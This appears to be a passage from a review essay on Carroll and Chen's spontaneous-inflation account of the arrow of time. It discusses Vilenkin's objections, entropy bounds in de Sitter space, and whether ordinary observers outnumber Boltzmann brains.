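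In *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time*, Sean Gryb argues that when cosmologists count states, they should treat two solutions that differ only in scale as one, because the overall size of the universe has no observable consequences, although its rate of change does. Gryb finds that this way of counting accounts for early smoothness in a Newtonian model and for the direction of the cosmological redshift in a simple expanding universe, given certain assumptions.

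This explanation has difficulty using Boltzmann's entropy, which requires a measure of volume that stays constant as states evolve. Lazarovici and Reichert point out that, for three particles, no continuous measure on the space of shapes and their rates of change has this property. If Barbour's group and Gryb are right, we may not need a past hypothesis, but the arrow of time would come from the dynamics of shapes rather than from entropy without a maximum, as Carroll and Chen suppose.

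### Can such a spacetime exist?

Carroll and Chen assume an infinite Cauchy surface so that every collapsing region has a larger expanding one around it. Vilenkin doubts that this is enough. If collapsing regions are distributed at random and fill more than about 30% of the volume, they merge into one infinite collapsing region instead of forming isolated black holes.

Vilenkin also has a more serious objection. He proves that the infinite surface cannot exist if the spacetime has a global Cauchy surface, as Carroll and Chen require, has no singularities outside black holes, and satisfies the null convergence condition. This condition roughly means that gravity focuses light rays and never spreads them apart, and all known classical matter satisfies it.

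The proof traces light rays backward in time from the surface of a sphere larger than the horizon, in the nearly empty, expanding space of the far future. The inward rays converge, as they would from any sphere. The outward rays also converge, because space shrinks backward in time faster than the rays spread. The null convergence condition then implies that neighbouring rays cross within a finite distance. After crossing, they no longer lie on the boundary of the sphere's past, so this boundary is finite and closes up on itself.

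The next step is to fill spacetime with the paths of imaginary observers who travel slower than light. Each path crosses the Cauchy surface exactly once and the boundary at most once, so the paths pair every point on the boundary with a different point on the Cauchy surface. A finite surface with no edge can be paired continuously in this way only with another finite surface, so the universe must be closed. Vilenkin outlines how to extend the proof to universes with black holes.

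A closed universe leaves much less room for generic conditions. If it contains enough ordinary matter, it collapses. It can avoid this by expanding quickly, but then it may collapse in the opposite direction of time. For a perfectly uniform universe whose matter has no negative pressure, Vilenkin calculates that the radius at the turning point must be between 1/√3 (about 0.58) and 1 times the de Sitter horizon to avoid both collapses.

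Irregularities make a smooth turning point even harder to achieve. A small irregularity in the far future grows as we follow it back towards the turning point, and becomes large enough to cause a collapse before we reach that point. Vilenkin concludes that the two expanding regions can join smoothly only if conditions in between are very special. In that case, the proposal closely resembles one by Anthony Aguirre and Steven Gratton, who openly impose a low-entropy condition at the turning point.

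The argument for special conditions is weaker than the proof that space is finite. Vilenkin could not derive a general limit on the size of an irregular universe at its turning point, and only considers a very large one unlikely.

Carroll's later version may also fare better than the original. According to *On the Carroll-Chen Model*, Carroll later treated the background as de Sitter space throughout, and described its middle moment as having the highest entropy possible for a single connected universe. Complete de Sitter space has finite slices and a turning point exactly as large as its horizon, so Vilenkin's proof does not exclude it. Vilenkin calls the vacuum at such a turning point a low-entropy condition, whereas Carroll considers empty space the natural state. But if the universe must be nearly empty at the turning point, Carroll and Chen can no longer claim that almost any state would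 suffice.

Vilenkin concedes that an infinite surface is possible if we allow singularities outside black holes. Random conditions on it would then produce some regions that inflate towards the future and others that inflate towards the past, with arrows of time pointing away from the surface. This achieves one of Carroll and Chen's main aims, and they had themselves allowed for future singularities. But the inflating regions would be rare and surrounded by singularities. Vilenkin also doubts that the surface would be generic, since a typical slice through such a spacetime would run into singularities.

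Quantum effects provide another way around the proof, because they can violate the null convergence condition. Small fluctuations probably do not help. If space empties out by itself, it should do so even in models where no fluctuation ever starts inflation, and the proof applies to those models. Violations near a singularity matter more, since they might replace the singularity with a smooth passage. Vilenkin accepts that this could open new possibilities for proposals like Carroll and Chen's.

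### Is entropy really unlimited?

A finite limit on entropy would undermine the proposal even if the spacetime could exist. Tom Banks has argued that a positive cosmological constant Λ fixes the number of possible quantum states of the universe. The logarithm of this number, in Planck units, would be

N = 3π/Λ,

which is the entropy of the de Sitter horizon. Entropy would then have a maximum, and the recurrences that Dyson, Kleban and Susskind described would follow.

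Raphael Bousso argued for a related limit on what one observer can see. When matter in de Sitter space drifts away from an observer and crosses the horizon, the observer loses sight of the matter's entropy, and the horizon grows. If the total of visible entropy and horizon entropy never falls, the matter cannot have had more entropy than the horizon gained. Bousso concluded that no observer in a universe with positive Λ can observe an entropy above 3π/Λ.

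*On the Carroll-Chen Model* uses Bousso's limit against the proposal. It argues that the best explanation of the limit is that de Sitter space has only finitely many states, as Banks says. It acknowledges exceptions in spacetimes with more than four dimensions, and possibly in one unusual four-dimensional case, but the limit still holds for empty de Sitter space.

Carroll and Chen considered a more general form of the limit in 2004. In this form, the area of a region's edge limits how much entropy can cross the paths of light rays sent inward from that edge. This limits the entropy of the whole region only if the rays eventually meet. In an inflating patch larger than its own horizon, space expands too fast for the rays to meet.

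When inflation ends and the expansion slows, the rays might meet after all. Carroll and Chen reply that the expansion is now accelerating again, which keeps the rays apart. They add that this may change if dark energy is not constant, so the recent hints that dark energy is changing matter here too.

Their reply shows that infinitely many states are compatible with the limit, but they only assume that infinitely many exist. Guth also said it was "certainly not clear" whether one should count entropy beyond the horizon.

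If de Sitter space has only finitely many states, creating baby universes does not avoid the problem, because unitary evolution cannot increase the number of states. *On the Carroll-Chen Model* is right that the proposal needs infinitely many states from the outset. The disagreement is about whether 3π/Λ limits the whole of de Sitter space or only the part that one observer can see. Bousso's argument about matter crossing a horizon establishes the limit only for what one observer can see, so the case for a finite total depends on Banks's further claim.

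In *Bumps on the Road to Here (from Eternity)*, Winsberg (2012) questions whether the total entropy of many universes has a clear meaning. When a baby universe pinches off, it takes its own space and time with it, so no interval of time separates an event in the baby universe from one in its parent. To say that their combined entropy increases, we would need a clock outside both, and Carroll explicitly rejects such an external time.

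Winsberg also thinks that Carroll uses "universe" in two senses, meaning the original parent universe when he says that the universe naturally begins with the highest possible entropy, and the whole collection of universes when he says that its entropy always increases. Once many universes are possible, it is no longer obvious why we should assign equal probabilities to the initial states of a single one.

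The objection about time applies mainly to Carroll's later version. In the 2004 paper, inflation begins inside existing space, and a single Cauchy surface can extend through both the old region and the new one. The two regions therefore share a time, but this version faces the initial singularity that Farhi and Guth found. Tunnelling might remove the singularity, but once a baby universe separates, it no longer shares a time with its parent.

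## Whether ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains

Even if empty space produces new universes, each with an arrow of time, most observers with our memories could still be lone brains. The infinite volume of de Sitter space makes both inflation and lone brains inevitable. Carroll and Chen argue that most observers live in the aftermath of inflation, but they compare inflation only with a hot Big Bang that fluctuates directly out of empty space, and do not count lone brains.

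### Carroll and Chen's two arguments

The first argument is that the likelihood of a fluctuation depends on where it starts. Empty de Sitter space is more likely to fluctuate into a patch ready to inflate than into a hot young universe, even though the hot universe has more entropy. Inflation can start when a single wave of the inflaton field climbs its potential, whereas a hot universe requires a huge number of waves to reach the right configuration at once. Carroll and Chen compare this to gas released from a tiny corner of a box. A moment later, the gas is more likely to occupy a medium-sized corner than the whole box, although filling the box would give it more entropy. They acknowledge that the claim should be checked quantitatively.

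Carroll and Chen find their other argument more persuasive. Once eternal inflation begins, it produces an infinite volume of habitable space, so most observers should live where inflation has ended, even if hot universes fluctuate into existence more often than inflation begins. They concede that it is extremely hard to calculate probabilities from infinite volumes, but think the argument is good enough to compare inflation with no inflation.

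### Fluctuations as decay in reverse

Carroll later co-wrote a paper that makes the argument about a single wave difficult to defend. In *Out of equilibrium*, Aguirre, Carroll and Johnson (2011) found that a system in equilibrium is most likely to reach a rare low-entropy state by following, in reverse, the path by which that state would normally decay. Because the laws are reversible, every history that leads into the state has a time-reversed counterpart that leads out of it.

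Their example is a piano in a sealed, indestructible box. Over some 10³⁵ years, the piano falls apart and turns into a hot gas of photons and neutrinos. After a wait of about exp(10³⁹), the gas can gradually become a piano again. Particles form atoms, the atoms form wood, and the wood forms a battered piano whose strings mend themselves. A Boltzmann brain would similarly assemble over eons into a cold, dead brain and then come to life.

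Aguirre and colleagues tested the idea on an inflaton with the same bowl-shaped potential that Carroll and Chen used, but with a far smaller mass relative to the expansion rate. They simulated 500,000 histories in a fixed de Sitter background and found 629 in which the field climbed to a chosen height. On average, the field's path up matched the reverse of its path down.

With gravity included, the path to inflation is much longer. An inflating patch normally produces hot matter, then galaxies, and finally empty space. When this history runs in reverse, matter gathers out of empty space, the universe contracts and smooths out, and radiation pushes the inflaton up its potential. The most likely route to inflation therefore passes through a hot, contracting universe. In equilibrium, such universes are exactly as common as hot, expanding ones, so inflation cannot be easier to reach than a hot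 Big Bang.

This conclusion depends on de Sitter space being in equilibrium, which Carroll and Chen deny. But Aguirre and colleagues warn that denying it may not be enough, because the products of the longest-lived vacuum still dominate under many ways of counting. They also object to arguments that rely on the volume inflation creates, because these arguments leave out the volume destroyed by the reversed inflation that leads up to inflation.

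Albrecht and Sorbo keep the assumption of equilibrium and argue that a small seed of inflation is a relatively likely fluctuation. They also apply this argument to Boltzmann brains. The seed grows into a large universe with many observers, so one such fluctuation produces more ordinary observers than brains. The 2011 paper strengthens Carroll and Chen's objection that inflation in reverse seems far too rare, because on its account the seed most likely comes from a universe undergoing that reversal.

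### How often brains and inflation occur

*Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) estimates that an object of mass M appears in de Sitter space of temperature T at a rate of roughly exp(−M/T). For a one-kilogram brain in our vacuum, this gives about exp(−10⁶⁹). Carroll's estimate of exp(−10⁶⁶) is higher mainly because he assumed a brain of about one gram.

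The 2004 estimate for a new burst of inflation is exp(−exp(10⁵⁶)). The exponent has about 4 × 10⁵⁵ digits, compared with 67 digits for the 10⁶⁶ in the estimate for Boltzmann brains. If both estimates are right, brains are overwhelmingly more common than new bursts of inflation.

But Carroll and Chen offered their figure only as a minimum, and the real rate depends on how large a fluctuation is needed to start inflation. At the threshold for eternal inflation, a patch with a radius of a thousand Planck lengths contains only as much energy as about ten milligrams of matter. If the fluctuation had to supply only that energy, inflation would start more often than even a one-gram brain would form. If starting inflation instead uses up nearly all the entropy of the de Sitter horizon, as Susskind's argument implies, it happens far less often than a brain forms.

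| Event in our de Sitter space | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| A one-gram brain forms | exp(−10⁶⁶) |
| A one-kilogram brain forms | exp(−10⁶⁹) |
| Inflation starts, at the 2004 minimum rate | exp(−exp(10⁵⁶)) |
| Inflation starts, at the cost of the horizon's entropy | exp(−10¹²⁰) |
| Inflation starts, at the cost of the patch's energy alone | exp(−10⁶⁴) |

Aguirre and colleagues list the tunnelling process of Farhi, Guth and Guven among the ways that inflation might be relatively likely to start. The dispute over whether that process can happen therefore also affects whether ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains. The 2004 calculation alone does not show that inflation is common enough for them to do so.

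### Comparing infinities

Even if inflation events are very rare, ordinary observers might outnumber Boltzmann brains if each event produces infinitely many ordinary observers. Winsberg considers this reply in *Bumps on the Road to Here (from Eternity)*. In a single universe, the Big Bang happens once while brains keep forming forever. In Carroll's picture, Big Bangs also happen repeatedly, so the argument that we are brains is less secure. But each new universe has only one Big Bang, followed by an endless future in which brains can form. Winsberg still thinks it plausible that brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, though he does not claim to prove it.

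Carroll and Chen's model contains infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains, so the ratio between them depends on the order in which we count. For example, if we list the whole numbers as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half are even. If we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, only a third are even, although both lists contain every number exactly once. Cosmologists therefore need a measure, a rule for comparing infinite numbers of events.

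De Simone and colleagues use the scale-factor cutoff measure. It starts from a finite patch of space and uses a clock that advances by one unit whenever distances grow by a factor of e. They count all the observers who appear before some cutoff time, calculate the ratio of brains to ordinary observers, and then move the cutoff towards infinity. In simple cases, the ratio is

(brains)/(ordinary observers) ≈ κ_B/κ,

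where κ_B is the rate at which brains form and κ the rate at which their vacuum decays, both per horizon volume and expansion time. A region of vacuum lasts about 1/κ expansion times and produces brains throughout, so faster decay means fewer brains. The formula ignores how rarely life evolves. Even if life had only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of appearing in a region as large as the observable universe, this would make no difference beside rates like exp(−10⁶⁶).

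Other measures give different answers. De Simone and colleagues report that a measure based on counting pocket universes seems to make Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers. The causal-patch measure, which counts only what a single observer could see or affect, can avoid this result, but it depends strongly on how the universe began. It therefore suits Carroll and Chen poorly, since they want the initial state not to matter.

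De Simone and colleagues also propose rejecting any measure under which Boltzmann brains greatly outnumber ordinary observers. This may be a reasonable way to choose a measure, but a measure chosen this way cannot provide independent evidence that ordinary observers outnumber the brains.

### Can the vacuum decay at the right speed?

Carroll and Chen allow the vacuum to decay, as long as the decay rate is well below one per horizon volume in each expansion time, although Vilenkin describes their proposal as assuming a stable vacuum. The question is whether a vacuum that decays this slowly can still decay fast enough to suppress Boltzmann brains.

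If we follow a finite region as it expands, Boltzmann brains eventually outnumber ordinary observers. The region produces a finite number of ordinary observers, but brains accumulate as long as its volume of de Sitter space grows. Don Page concluded that our vacuum should decay within about 20 billion years, which would prevent this growth. But Carroll and Chen need the growth, because it guarantees that inflation will eventually begin.

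The scale-factor measure is much more permissive because the vacuum only has to decay faster than brains form. For one-kilogram brains, any rate between about exp(−10⁶⁹) and well below one meets both conditions. De Simone and colleagues estimate that our vacuum decays at a rate of at least exp(−10⁶⁰) in theories with supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between two basic classes of particles. Only brains lighter than about a millionth of a gram could form faster than that. In some string theory models, the rate is at least exp(−10²²).

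This would solve the problem if new pocket universes came from some other vacuum. In Carroll and Chen's proposal, they come from the same kind of empty space that our universe is becoming. The closest toy model in the 2008 paper has a habitable vacuum that can jump up to a high-energy inflating vacuum or decay into a dead end. If the habitable vacuum decays more slowly than the inflating one, it fills nearly all of space. New universes then depend on rare upward jumps, and the ratio becomes roughly

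κ_B/κ_up,

where κ_up is the rate of those jumps. A vacuum that decays quickly by ordinary standards can still fail this test.

Carroll and Chen's inflaton has no high-energy vacuum, so the toy model only approximates their proposal. But it shows why the rate at which inflation starts matters so much. Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers if that rate is the 2004 minimum or exp(−10¹²⁰), while ordinary observers are the majority if it is exp(−10⁶⁴).

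The proposal could also survive if most new universes came from a different de Sitter vacuum in which brains cannot form. De Simone and colleagues think the longest-lived vacua probably have very low energy and physics too simple for complex structures. Inflation would still begin in empty space, as Carroll and Chen suggest, but usually not in the empty space that follows a universe like ours.

This solution works only if no other vacuum produces too many brains. String theory may allow some 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua, and the brains from a single one could outnumber all the ordinary observers. If any computer that reproduces human thought counts as a brain, the brains need not resemble ours. De Simone and colleagues estimate that a brain stores about 10¹⁶ bits, and that a computer with this capacity could form at a rate of at most exp(−10¹⁶) in the most favourable vacuum. This upper limit is far higher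 than a decay rate of exp(−10²²). However, they know of no realistic computer that could reach it, and a more conservative model based on a gas gives exp(−10²¹).

If a stable, flat vacuum with zero energy can produce Boltzmann brains at all, they always outnumber ordinary observers under the scale-factor measure. Such a vacuum has no temperature, so the usual estimate for brains falls to zero. Carroll and Chen likewise ignored zero-temperature fluctuations when they calculated the rate of inflation. If those fluctuations can create objects, they might create both brains and new inflating universes, and the comparison with ordinary observers would have to be redone.

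### Empty space without fluctuations

Kimberly Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack gave a more radical answer in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014), arguing that brains never form in empty de Sitter space. A quantum field in its vacuum state gives varying results when someone measures it, but the state itself does not change. In their view, nothing fluctuates unless the state evolves or something, such as a measuring device, records the changes. As de Sitter space expands, matter and radiation pass out through each horizon, and the region inside settles into an unchanging vacuum with no recording devices.

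The argument requires a theory with infinitely many possible quantum states, which Carroll and Chen also assume. If there were finitely many, recurrences would produce Boltzmann brains again. The argument also relies on the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, in which the quantum state never collapses.

But Boddy, Carroll and Pollack's argument also casts doubt on the 2004 mechanism. One of their main examples is a massive field in a fixed de Sitter background, the same setting in which Carroll and Chen calculated the chance of inflation. If the temperature of empty space produces no real events, it can neither assemble a brain nor raise the inflaton to a higher potential energy. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack also conclude that vacuum states do not jump to higher energies, and that eternal inflation is much less common than cosmologists often suppose.

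A version of the proposal might still work if de Sitter space is not truly stationary and creates baby universes through a slow change in its quantum state. New universes could then form without Boltzmann brains also forming. Carroll and Chen call de Sitter space metastable, but they would need a working theory of that change to replace their thermal calculation.

### Are we typical?

The discussion so far has assumed that we should worry if most observers are Boltzmann brains. This relies on typicality, the assumption that we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from some class of observers. In *Are We Typical?* (2007), James Hartle and Mark Srednicki argue that we can't take typicality for granted. They imagine a theory that predicts far more intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere than on Earth, and argue that it would be absurd to reject the theory just because it makes humans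 atypical.

The example is convincing, but we can tell that we are not Jovians, whereas a Boltzmann brain can have exactly our memories. De Simone and colleagues therefore consider only the observers who share all of one person's memories and thoughts at a given moment. If nearly all of these observers are Boltzmann brains, that person should expect the next observation to be incoherent. This argument requires a much weaker assumption than that we are typical of all intelligent life.

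De Simone and colleagues conclude that the continued order of the world counts against theories in which Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers. Carroll once similarly described the problem with such theories as a "direct disagreement between theory and observation". Winsberg objects that no record can show that we are not Boltzmann brains, because a Boltzmann brain could have the same record. He is right that past observations cannot settle this, since our memory of them could be false.

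Carroll's later argument avoids this objection. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that anyone who concludes they are probably a Boltzmann brain must also conclude that their beliefs about physics are probably false. Those beliefs were their reason for believing in the brains, so the reasoning undermines itself, a problem Carroll calls cognitive instability. It means that we could not have good evidence that we are typical observers in a universe full of Boltzmann brains, though it does not prove that such a universe is impossible.

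Winsberg accepts that the reasoning is unstable but thinks there is a simpler remedy than a new cosmology, which is to add a "Near Past Hypothesis" stating that we live after the Big Bang but before the universe first reaches equilibrium or becomes de Sitter space. He would justify it the same way as the past hypothesis, as something we must assume to do physics at all. Carroll wants the result to follow from the theory instead. If Winsberg's remedy is acceptable, the Boltzmann brain problem gives us no special reason to prefer Carroll and Chen's proposal, because the same postulate works for a single universe with one Big Bang.

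*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) rejects judging cosmological theories by the Boltzmann brains they predict. It argues that even in a universe without Boltzmann brains, we would have to conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains unless we made a prior assumption about which patterns to expect. It recommends a universal inductive prior, which in effect gives more weight to experiences that a short computer program could generate. Citing work by Marcus Hutter and Markus Müller, it argues that observers who reason this way will consider themselves ordinary even if they know their universe is full of Boltzmann brains.

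If we can't infer what we are from the number of Boltzmann brains, the brains would no longer threaten Carroll and Chen's proposal, but their argument from the infinite volume that inflation creates would also be weaker. They argue that we should expect to live after inflation because most observers do. It is hard to see why we could infer where we live from the number of observers after inflation if we can't infer what we are from the number of brains.
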